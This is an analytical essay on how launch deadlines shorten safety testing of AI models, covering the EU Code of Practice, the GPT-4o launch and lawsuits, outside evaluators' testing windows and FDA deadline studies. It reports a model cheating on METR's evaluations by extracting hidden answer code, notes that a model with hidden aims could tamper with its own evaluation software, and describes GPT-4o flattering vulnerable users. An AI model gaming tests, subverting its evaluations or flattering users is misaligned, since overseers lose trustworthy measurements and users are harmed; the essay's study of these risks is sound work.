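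The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the code commits to releasing a model only if the risks are acceptable under criteria the company has already defined. Otherwise it has to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again. It can accept a fault only if the remaining risk still meets those criteria, with a safety margin in case the tests underestimated the model.

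Signing is voluntary. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, EU regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which is a strong incentive to sign.

A company that launches on time and repairs a fault later may still have to do another safety assessment. Under the Code, if it deliberately changes a model already on sale in a way that materially undermines its earlier case that the model is safe, it has to finish a new assessment before customers get the changed version. Further training can be such a change.

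### What gives way

If management won't move the date, it has six main ways to save time. Only one of them, a narrower release, lowers the risk to the public. The other five don't change how dangerous the model is, and they leave people knowing less about it.

| What gives way | Effect on the risk | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| The number of tests | None; the developer knows less | A gap, if they know which tests to expect |
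| The depth of the tests | None; the model may look less capable than it is | A result that looks complete |
| Testing of the final checkpoint | None; earlier results may be too high or too low | Whatever the system card discloses |
| Outside evaluators' time | None; fewer independent findings | The evaluators' names, often without dates |
| The system card's punctuality | None, if the work behind it is finished | A missing document |
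| The breadth of the release | Lower, as long as the limits hold | Who can use the model |

Skipping a test does the least damage when the remaining tests can predict its result. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used older models' benchmark scores, plus a few from a new model, to predict the new model's other scores. For eight models launched in early 2025, the median error was between 6 and 12.4 points with one score from the new model, and between 0.5 and 3.7 points with ten. A developer could evidently skip many ordinary benchmarks and lose little information.

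Treating tests of dangerous capabilities the same way on this evidence would be a mistake, because the median describes a typical benchmark, while safety testers are looking for the one result that doesn't fit the pattern. The median could look good even if the predictions badly underestimated a model's ability to design pathogens.

Shallower tests are harder for outsiders to notice. The tester runs every planned test but gives the model fewer attempts, simpler tools or less time for each task. These limits can change the result a great deal. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with an experimental scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps) as with the standard one. A team without time to build the better scaffold would have reported less than half that score, and its results would have looked just as complete.

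*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that companies design their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch rather than to find as many failures as possible, and that competition leaves less time for testers to attack the model. This account of the incentives is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often this happens. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that eight people who had worked on OpenAI's models complained to the Financial Times in April 2025 that testing had become less thorough, with less time for reducing risks.

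People may also have less time to check the tests themselves. Anthropic disclosed that, "under time pressure", its staff had relied heavily on Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyse the results and fix problems. A model with hidden aims could use such access to make itself look safer. Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6 because it had found no sign of such aims. But it warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It deserves some credit for disclosing this reliance, since outsiders couldn't have learned of it from the test scores.

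Testing an earlier checkpoint can be a sensible precaution. Anthropic tested the final version of Opus 4.6 and several versions from during training, including some without safety training. Some did better on weapons tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic counted every version's scores in its final assessment and often reported the highest, so the earlier tests could only make the model look more dangerous. A developer that tests an early version instead of the final one may miss abilities added by later training.

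Taking the highest score also works only for capabilities. A developer has to test the launched model itself to find out whether it refuses dangerous requests.

A shorter window cuts outside evaluators' testing time disproportionately, because they first have to set up their access and adapt their tests. If this takes three working days, reducing the window from 20 working days to five cuts testing from 17 days to two. The EU Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, not as a hard minimum. It also requires signatories to give outside evaluators adequate time. However, a signatory can do without outside evaluators if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

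A late system card needn't mean late testing. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.6, it said it had already prepared a separate report on the risk of the model sabotaging people's work, which it published five days later. Customers had to decide whether to use the model without the report, but Anthropic had the analysis when it decided to launch. The EU Code similarly lets a signatory deliver its full safety report to the EU's AI Office up to 15 business days late if the office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith. The signatory must still send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. But if the analysis itself is late, the company has launched without knowing whether the risks are acceptable, and readers won't be able to tell that from a polished report published three weeks later.

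A narrower release means fewer people can run into a fault or exploit it. The Code lists staged access among the possible safeguards. If a model fails once in 1,000 conversations, a preview with 10,000 conversations a day produces about ten failures a day, and a public launch with ten million produces about 10,000. The benefit lasts only as long as the restriction, and a company that has also promised general availability on a certain day has a second fixed date to meet.

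### A formal model of tests that fall behind

Cutting a testing window affects the model about to launch. Competition can also leave a company without good tests for its next model. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) describe this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*.

The paper places all dangers on a single scale, y, and assumes that tests can be ranked by how severe a danger they detect. Test sensitivity, r(y), is the rate at which testers detect danger level y if they ignore any tests for greater dangers. Testers estimate the AI model's danger as the highest level they detect. The paper assumes there are no false alarms, so this estimate can be too low but never too high.

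The chance that y is the highest level detected is its sensitivity multiplied by the chance that testers detect nothing above it. From this, the authors derive the probability that the estimate is no higher than y:

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du),

where the integral runs from y up to the model's true level. If the sensitivity is a constant, k, the chance of completely missing that a model has passed a danger threshold is e^(−kd), where d is how far past the threshold it is. The estimate falls short of the truth by about 1/k on average.

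In the paper's illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. One set of tests has a sensitivity of 2 and a weaker set has 0.5. By the time a model reaches level 10, there is an 8% chance that the weaker set has missed the crossing. In a second version, the sensitivity of both sets drops to 0.1 above level 6, as if the evaluators had run out of money to design harder tests. The weaker set then misses the crossing about 40% of the time and the stronger one about 10%. Good tests just past the threshold therefore make up for much of the lost sensitivity at higher levels.

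Bova and colleagues argue that competition creates this kind of gap. The first company to launch gains users, who attract more users, so every company wants to keep its evaluations short and predictable. A company that can guess its rivals' release schedule may also treat it as a "soft deadline". The people who described OpenAI's shorter testing said the company made the change to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

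The paper simulates developers investing heavily in new tests at first and then quickly cutting back. The estimates become more accurate for a while, because the early money paid for tests of dangers that models hadn't reached yet. Then the models advance beyond what those tests can measure. Just past the danger threshold, the estimates fall far behind, and testers will probably miss the crossing. The paper warns that the good early results could persuade people that the dangers are well understood. It also finds that the longer developers delay building good tests, the more they have to spend in a shorter time to have even a moderate chance of detecting the danger.

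The authors take the fall in investment from earlier models of technology races and work out its consequences, so their simulation doesn't prove that competition reduces testing. Their model has no launch date or testing window, so a company can't use it to work out what another week of tests is worth. It also leaves out repairs, the harm a dangerous model would do, and the decision whether to launch. The authors acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real tests produce false alarms, several moderate abilities can be more dangerous together than separately, and r(y) is hard to work out from published results.

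*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers one explanation for why a company would cut its safety work. It describes developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, where the leader gains more than the followers. Because each developer fears that another will finish first, they bypass their safeguards even though the result could be ruinous. The argument applies only weakly to a launch timed to precede a rival's keynote, where the prize is a week of good publicity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition doesn't always make products less safe. Legal liability, cooperation between companies and customers' preference for reliable systems can all counter the pressure to cut safety work, so the effect of competition has to be shown for each setting.

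### The case for deadlines

Testing can always continue, because clean results never prove that a model is safe. A deadline makes people decide which questions matter, book the experts, reserve the computers and stop adding features. Without a deadline, a safety team might spend a month refining a benchmark whose result it could have predicted from ten other benchmarks.

Extra testing also has diminishing returns. For the failure that occurs once in 1,000 trials, the first week of testing gives a 63% chance of seeing it. The second week adds 23 percentage points, the third about 9 and the fourth about 3. At some point the company would learn more from a small preview with real users or from designing a different test.

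Delay can even be bad for safety. If GPT-5.2 was safer than its predecessors, as OpenAI claimed, postponing it would have kept customers on less safe models for longer.

All this assumes that the company can still hold a model back. If it will launch on the set date whatever the testers find, the deadline only determines when they stop testing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has the rare failure discussed earlier. If the company holds back every model in which testers find the failure, the chance of launching a model that has it falls to 3.7% after one week of testing and 0.5% after three. If the company launches regardless, the chance stays at 10% in both cases.

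It helps if someone has written authority to stop a launch. The EU Code expects signatories to put someone in charge of monitoring risk who doesn't also run research or products, and to give the people assessing risks enough independence. But the person monitoring risk doesn't have to make the decision. For Opus 4.6, a separate team inside Anthropic reviewed the evidence. The chief executive, who also answers for revenue, and the officer responsible for the safety framework then decided which safeguards the model required.

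Formal authority to stop a launch may not be enough when the date is close. Bova and colleagues say that evaluators under a tight deadline commonly dismiss an early warning as a false alarm, then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. A company can make this less likely by agreeing beforehand which results would stop the launch and by having something else ready to release that day, such as a preview, a smaller model or a product that runs on the old model. It also helps to wait for the test results before planning a celebration. OpenAI reportedly sent out invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before its safety team had run the tests.

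## The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its I/O conference. Outsiders know more than usual about the preparations because employees complained to reporters and a member of the safety testing team confirmed part of their account.

Most of the detail comes from two articles. The Washington Post published the first in July 2024, and the Sun Journal also carried it. It draws on interviews with three unnamed people familiar with the matter and an unnamed representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks. The second, *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), draws on Fortune's interviews with unnamed current and former employees, which confirmed parts of an earlier Wall Street Journal report. According to Axios'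 *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024), the Journal had found that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite concerns that it was too risky and hadn't been tested enough.

### The weeks around the launch

| Date in 2024 | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| April | OpenAI's leaders agree on a fallback in case the tests go badly | The preparedness representative, in the Post |
| Before testing begins | OpenAI invites employees to a launch party | Unnamed sources, in the Post |
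| About 4–6 May | Testers receive the model | An estimate from the reported length of testing |
| 13 May | OpenAI launches GPT-4o | Public record |
| 14 May | Google opens I/O; OpenAI announces the departure of its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever | Public record |
| Some time after launch | A researcher finds a worrying result on persuasion | One source, in Kahn and colleagues |
| August | OpenAI publishes the system card | Public record |

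GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big opportunity to apply its new Preparedness Framework. In April, the preparedness representative realised that time for testing would be tight and raised this with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

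His team then planned to have "all systems go the moment we have the model". It rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time to review the results.

The Post reported that testing lasted a single week. One of Fortune's sources said it lasted nine days, with working days of more than 20 hours. The estimate in the table assumes that testing continued up to the launch. Nine 20-hour days add up to 180 hours, or four and a half ordinary working weeks. Long hours can make up for much of the lost working time, but someone who has slept four hours a night for a week is in poor condition to judge a borderline result.

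According to the same source, the safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier models when they asked, but this time she said the date couldn't change.

Accounts differ on whether the testers finished. The preparedness representative said a week was enough to complete the tests, although he acknowledged the timing had been "squeezed". Kahn and colleagues report that the testing was "not entirely concluded or verified" at launch and that the safety team had given only a preliminary judgment that the model was safe. Both accounts could be true if the testers had run every test but hadn't checked all the results.

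OpenAI didn't release everything it had shown on stage. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that customers would have to wait until autumn for the new voice functions. Voice had been a large part of the demonstration. OpenAI kept its launch date by holding features back, which gave testers several more months to work on them.

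The resignations are weaker evidence than they first appear. Jan Leike, who led research on controlling future AI systems, left within days of the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But he was criticising several years of decisions, and he was not on the team that tested GPT-4o. Sutskever had been absent from the company since the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. William Saunders, a research engineer who complained that safety work was rushed to meet launch dates, had resigned in February, before anyone tested GPT-4o under the new framework.

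OpenAI published the system card about 12 weeks after the launch. Until then, customers and outside researchers had no full report to check the company's assurances against.

### What the lawsuits add

In August 2025, a family sued OpenAI over a death they blamed on GPT-4o. Seven more suits followed in November, four on behalf of people who died by suicide and three by survivors. Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which filed the seven suits with another legal group, accuses OpenAI of compressing months of safety testing into one week to get ahead of Google.

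Tech Justice Law's 2026 complaint, *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, makes a more specific accusation about Altman. The plaintiff's lawyers allege that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o later in 2024, after rigorous testing. They allege that in spring Altman learned Google would present its own model on 14 May, scrapped the plan and ordered a launch on 13 May.

The paragraph making this allegation cites no document, witness or article. The lawyers do cite evidence that the testing period was short, but it comes mostly from the press, including employees' remarks that reporters had already published. A dozen complaints that repeat the same articles are no stronger as evidence on this point than the articles themselves.

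The lawyers allege that Altman personally overruled the safety team, while Fortune's source said Murati refused the request, though both accounts may be true. The complaint quotes a tester calling the shorter testing "reckless", but the quotation comes from a Financial Times report of April 2025, so the tester may well have been talking about a later model.

OpenAI told the Post that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it acknowledged that the launch was stressful. It told Fortune that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. In its court filings, OpenAI also describes ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Product liability law traditionally covers products and not services, so this defence could defeat some of the claims even if OpenAI did hurry the launch.

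In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve of the cases. The lawyers had asked for this the previous November, when there were eight, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss a related suit, ruling that it could continue alongside a state case about the same events, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He didn't decide whether OpenAI had tested the model properly.

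More plaintiffs joined the litigation in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new cases in San Francisco that month. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families there were still learning whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

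If the cases continue, OpenAI may have to hand over internal schedules and messages from spring 2024. Those could settle what the original launch date was. The plaintiffs may not need them, because they could win on the claim that OpenAI designed the product defectively without proving why it launched when it did.

### Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit

Witnesses have discussed OpenAI's launches under oath, but in a lawsuit over the company's charitable mission, which Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning. The case was tried in spring 2026. The judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

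Murati's testimony that Altman misled her about a safety board review concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model earlier than GPT-4o, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. An expert on non-profit organisations later testified that no board should accept such conduct. He was giving an opinion on facts that Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), so his testimony was not evidence that they were true.

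Helen Toner and Natasha McCauley, two former directors who criticised Altman at the trial, had left OpenAI's board months before GPT-4o came out, so they couldn't have seen how the company chose the date. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, still worked there in May 2024. She testified that OpenAI had moved its attention from research to commercial products, but the report of her testimony doesn't mention GPT-4o. Murati would be the best witness, since she presented the launch and reportedly refused to postpone it.

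If Altman misled Murati about one model's review, it is more plausible that he would put pressure on another model's review, but this doesn't establish that he moved GPT-4o's launch date.

### Did Google's conference set the date?

Kahn and colleagues write that OpenAI chose the deadline largely because of Google. According to their sources, OpenAI knew that Google would announce many new AI features at I/O and give a first look at a model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's. OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from Google and avoid the impression that Google was pulling ahead, so it scheduled its event for the day before I/O.

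The launch date supports the Fortune sources' account, since a weekday picked at random in May 2024 had only about a 4% chance of being the one before Google I/O. People remember the launch partly for its date, as with the other well-known cases, which weakens this evidence. But the sources claim to know why OpenAI chose the day, and the coincidence makes their account more believable.

OpenAI's denial is hard to reconcile with what its preparedness representative said. The representative arranged a fallback and warned the reviewers weeks beforehand that they would have to hurry. If readiness alone had determined the date, the company could have waited until the testers had enough time.

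The date also seems to have influenced which product OpenAI presented. On the morning of I/O, Palazzolo and Huang wrote in *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’* that OpenAI's expected search product might not be ready and that GPT-5 wasn't either. They thought OpenAI might still have drawn some attention away from Google with a 26-minute demonstration of GPT-4o.

OpenAI therefore probably chose 13 May because of Google. The plaintiffs' larger claim, that Altman brought the launch forward from later in the year, remains unproven. OpenAI's safety team had already tested an earlier version of GPT-4o, and outside red-teamers had worked on successive snapshots for several months. A company planning a spring launch would have done this testing, but a company planning an autumn launch might have done it too. Only the original schedule would show whether the testers lost a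 few days or several months because of Google's conference.

### Did the date shorten the testing?

The evidence that the preparedness team's work was hurried is much better, because the team's representative had no obvious reason to make it look that way. He said the company was rethinking its approach and that after the launch, "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

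The model's late arrival was also part of the problem. The testers had rehearsed and were waiting for it. If the near-final checkpoint had arrived in mid-April, they could have had four weeks to test it and still met the launch date.

How much time the testers lost is uncertain. The lawyers in the Carrier case compare GPT-4o's one week of final tests for catastrophic risks with more than six months of safety evaluations for GPT-4. This comparison is unfair because the six months cover safety work on a model that was still changing, and GPT-4o also went through months of safety work if outside red-teaming is counted. A fair comparison would need the dates when the final tests of both models began.

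OpenAI's commitment to allow more time didn't end the disputes. One of Fortune's sources said that Altman had pushed to release o1, the company's next major model, almost as soon as it was trained. The source said he wanted to prove to investors in the funding round then under way that OpenAI was still ahead, and that he overruled teams that thought the model wasn't ready. Two members of the board's safety committee replied that the o1 release had demonstrated rigorous evaluations. The claim about Altman comes from one anonymous source, but it is more direct evidence than the dates alone that fundraising affected a launch.

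### Would a longer window have caught something?

The best candidate is the result on persuasion, meaning how well the model can change people's minds or get them to do something. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk in this category, and its policy ruled out releasing a model rated "high". According to one of Fortune's sources, a safety researcher told colleagues after the launch that GPT-4o might actually be "high".

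OpenAI says the higher ratings came from a flaw in the method of those later tests, and no outside group has published a test that settles the matter. With more time, the company might have had this argument before millions of people were using the model. It could then have used its fallback if the researcher was right, or found the flaw and launched with more confidence if the method was wrong. Fortune doesn't report when the researcher got the result, so it's unclear whether a short delay, such as two weeks, would have been enough.

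The lawsuits mostly concern a different danger from the ones OpenAI's catastrophic-risk tests covered. The plaintiffs say GPT-4o flattered users, agreed with their delusions and encouraged them to rely on it emotionally. Nothing suggests that a few more weeks of those tests would have revealed this. OpenAI defined a catastrophe as an incident that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harmed or killed many people. Even the persuasion category was a poor fit, because a chatbot can agree with someone's delusions without changing their mind.

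In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI lists self-harm among the forbidden content that its red-teamers tried to get from the model, and psychology among their fields of expertise. A red-teamer can ask for instructions on self-harm and see whether the model refuses, but this test may miss harm to a lonely person who talks to the model every evening and never asks for such instructions. The card also discusses emotional reliance, but only as a subject for further study, and OpenAI didn't set a limit that the model had to meet before launch.

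According to the Carrier complaint, OpenAI introduced a memory feature in September 2024 that carried personal details from one conversation to the next, and updated GPT-4o in November 2024 and January 2025. In April 2025 it released another update that made the model excessively agreeable, and withdrew it about a week later. OpenAI explained that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time".

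The May 2024 deadline can't have shortened the testing of an update released eleven months later. More time might not have solved the update's problem with flattery either. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2025 that none of the tests it used to decide whether to release the update specifically checked for flattery.

The Carrier complaint suggests that the later versions mattered more. Her lawyers describe ChatGPT's replies about suicidal thoughts as appropriate throughout 2024 and in January 2025, although GPT-4o had been the default since May 2024. They would have had every reason to quote worse replies from the model's first months if they had found any. They do count the switch to GPT-4o among the changes that made ChatGPT more emotionally engaging, and this is only one user's experience. But it is hard to blame the single week of testing for behaviour that even the plaintiffs' lawyers place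 mostly in 2025.

They could answer that the later updates built on a model that OpenAI had designed from the beginning to keep people talking. If testers had looked for emotional reliance in May 2024, the company might have had a test ready for the April update. This argument is reasonable, but it is as much about which tests OpenAI chose as about how much time it had to run them.

Tech Justice Law Project also alleges that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, or prone to flattery. The group's press release doesn't include those warnings. If they exist, OpenAI's testers had noticed the danger, and more time for testing would have helped only if the company's leaders had been willing to act on the findings.

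OpenAI could have measured emotional reliance before launch by simulating users who came back day after day in growing distress, and checking whether the model encouraged them to seek help from other people. This might have taken a few extra weeks. OpenAI could also have followed a small group of volunteers for several months, but that would have required a much later launch, or a limited release with the results due before everyone else got access.

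## How long models are tested, and whether shorter testing lets more problems through

OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. Two years later, some of its testers reportedly had less than a week to test a new model. Comparing the two periods has the same flaw as the comparison with GPT-4o's week, because GPT-4 was still changing during those six months, yet people often cite the figures to show that safety testing has collapsed. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4 but not the one OpenAI launched.

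### The Financial Times investigation

The report of less than a week for testing comes from interviews the Financial Times conducted in April 2025 with people who had worked on OpenAI's models. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) described the change as a drop from months to days. The model immediately concerned was o3, which reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI launched it on 16 April. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

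The newspaper's sources also complained about what the tests covered. A model that is poor at helping with a dangerous virus may do much better after fine-tuning, which is extra training on specialised examples. Someone who stole the model could fine-tune it this way, so a careful developer tries it first. Doing so takes purpose-built data, outside experts and a lot of work. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done such tests only on older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI said that GPT-4o could solve one biological task after fine-tuning, but it gave no such result for newer models. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much more capable fine-tuning would make o1 or o3-mini.

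A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the models it then released. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said automation had made testing more efficient.

Automation could reasonably explain part of the change, but it doesn't explain the missing fine-tuning tests, because much of the work in those tests is preparing data and consulting experts. The reply about checkpoints may also be right, since the last changes before a launch are often small, but an outsider would need test results from both versions to check it.

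The dispute over o3 is about how thorough the tests were, because OpenAI did complete a formal assessment. OpenAI reported in the system card that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and concluded that the model didn't reach the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI research. The launch was the first under the second version of the Preparedness Framework, which the company had published the day before.

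### How long outside evaluators had

METR's access is the easiest to follow because the organization has tested many of OpenAI's models. It received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025. It had about three weeks with o3 and about four with GPT-5.

Three weeks was still too short for METR to find out what o3 could do. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it tested the model "in a relatively short time" and used only simple agent scaffolds. METR expected more effort to produce higher scores.

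METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, presumably with fewer refusals, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the working a model writes out before its answer. METR described this access in detail but did not say how many days it had for testing. Its report is dated 26 June, 13 days before the model opened to the public on 9 July, according to Forkast.

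SecureBio, another evaluator of that model, focuses on biological risks and tested several checkpoints as they became available. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for the checkpoint that SecureBio understood to be representative of the launch version. This is a sensible way to use a long testing period, because evaluators can start early and still base their conclusions on something close to the final model.

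The table lists the available figures. A dash means that no published figure or clear statement is known.

| Model | Launch | Internal testers | Outside evaluators | Final checkpoint tested? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | About 180 days, on a changing model | METR's predecessor: – | Not by METR's predecessor | OpenAI; City AM |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 7 or 9 days for catastrophic risks | Red-teamers: several months, on changing versions | – | Washington Post; Fortune; OpenAI |
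| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | – | METR: 7 days | Not by METR | METR |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Under 7 days for some testers | METR: about 21 days | – | Financial Times; METR |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – | METR: about 28 days | Yes, by OpenAI | METR; Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | – | – | Yes, by Anthropic | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 as a preview; 9 July for the public | – | METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research: – | Yes, by METR | METR; SecureBio; Forkast |
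| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | – | Outside jailbreak testers: – | – | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | – | METR, UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design: – | – | Hindustan Times |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | – | UK AI Security Institute, Irregular, Sequitur Research: – | – | thezvi |

Even a "yes" in the table can be hard to verify. *Silent Updates* (2026), a paper on what developers disclose after launch, notes that OpenAI reported GPT-5's safety scores under the general names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Developers who pay for the model can choose a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI didn't state in the system card which dated version it tested, so an outsider who repeats a test and gets a worse result can't tell whether OpenAI's measurement was wrong or the model was different.

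### Did the windows shrink?

Testing periods at OpenAI probably got shorter up to the spring of 2025. The evidence is testimony from people who worked there, and OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient but did not claim that testing took as long as before. The outside evaluator METR then had longer access to OpenAI's models during 2025, rising from one week to three and then four. Three figures from one evaluator and one developer are too few to establish a trend, and they don't show how long OpenAI's own testers had.

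No testing length is available for any of the five 2026 models in the table, including Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic says it tested for longer than earlier models. A developer with an unusually long testing window would have an obvious reason to publish its length, so the missing figures are slight evidence against windows having grown a lot. But confidentiality agreements or neglect could also explain why the figures are missing.

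An order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 may have created a reason for longer testing windows. It invites developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, says this access can last up to 30 days and may extend to "trusted partners" chosen by the government. An earlier draft provided for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

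If developers have to finish a model a month early for the government, other evaluators could test it during that month too. But the government gets at most 30 days, participation is voluntary and the agencies can't veto a launch. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for public release on 26 June, only 24 days after Trump signed the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI models, hasn't published how many days it had with any model in the table.

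More frequent launches also make long testing periods harder to maintain. A company with 14 launch dates a year, roughly OpenAI's recent rate, would have about seven models in testing at any time if it tested each one for six months. To manage that, it would have to hire many more testers or rely on earlier results when a new model differs little from the last one. Relying on earlier results is reasonable for a small update, so a shorter testing period in 2026 wouldn't necessarily mean that the company took more risk.

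Cheating by models, as well as a lack of time, can now limit what evaluators learn. METR wanted to estimate the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. If it excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

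METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied mainly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the general trend to conclude that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI research. Another two weeks with the same tasks would have barely narrowed the range. METR needed tasks that a model couldn't cheat on, and evaluators have to build those before testing begins.

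### System cards that came after the launch

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card. Within days, the company opened the model to everyone with a free Gemini account. It published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch.

Google explained that this was an experimental, limited release to gather feedback before it finished the product. It planned to publish a model card once the model became generally available, and said it had already done safety tests and adversarial red-teaming.

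If Google had finished its safety testing before the launch, only the model card was late. But anyone with a free account could use the model, so the release was hardly limited. Google had originally planned to publish the card at general availability, which came on 17 June, 12 weeks after the launch. That would have left users without a card for as long as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise made at an international AI summit in Seoul to be open about its safety testing.

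Google's card took 16 working days, one more than the EU's later Code of Practice allows for a late report to regulators.

Other companies have done similar things. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a 2026 model, doesn't cover the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro. For GPT-5, OpenAI had explained that the Pro version was the same model using more computing power on each answer, so it relied on the standard model's safety results instead of repeating the tests. That seems fair for testing whether a model refuses forbidden requests, but it is less convincing for dangerous capabilities, since customers pay for the Pro version because it can solve harder problems.

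### Drug approvals just before a deadline

To find out whether shorter testing lets more problems through, a researcher would need to know how long many models were tested and have a reliable count of the faults that appeared after each launch. Nobody has published such data for AI. For drugs, there are records of how long regulators took and of many later safety problems.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new medicines and decides whether companies may sell them. Until 1992 it had no deadlines, and patients and drug companies complained that it was too slow. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay fees to help fund the reviews and the agency promises to decide faster. By 2008 the FDA aimed to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for drugs it considered a priority. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by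 FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

No law forces the FDA to meet the deadlines, but if it often missed them it would risk losing the fees, because Congress has to renew the programme every few years. The fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA planned to spend on reviewing new drugs in 2008.

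*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (New England Journal of Medicine, March 2008), found that after the law took effect, the FDA's approvals of new drugs bunched together in the last weeks before the deadlines. The paper then compared drugs approved in the final two months before the deadline with drugs approved at any other time.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of a withdrawal are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other. The drugs approved just before the deadline did worse on all three measures:

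- Companies withdrew them for safety reasons more often (odds ratio 5.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8).
- They more often received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious, after approval (4.4, from 1.2 to 20.5).
- Companies more often stopped selling at least one form of the drug, such as a particular tablet (3.3, from 1.5 to 7.5).

The very wide intervals are a sign that the researchers had few withdrawals and warnings to study. A few mistakes in the data could therefore change the result considerably, and the FDA soon found some.

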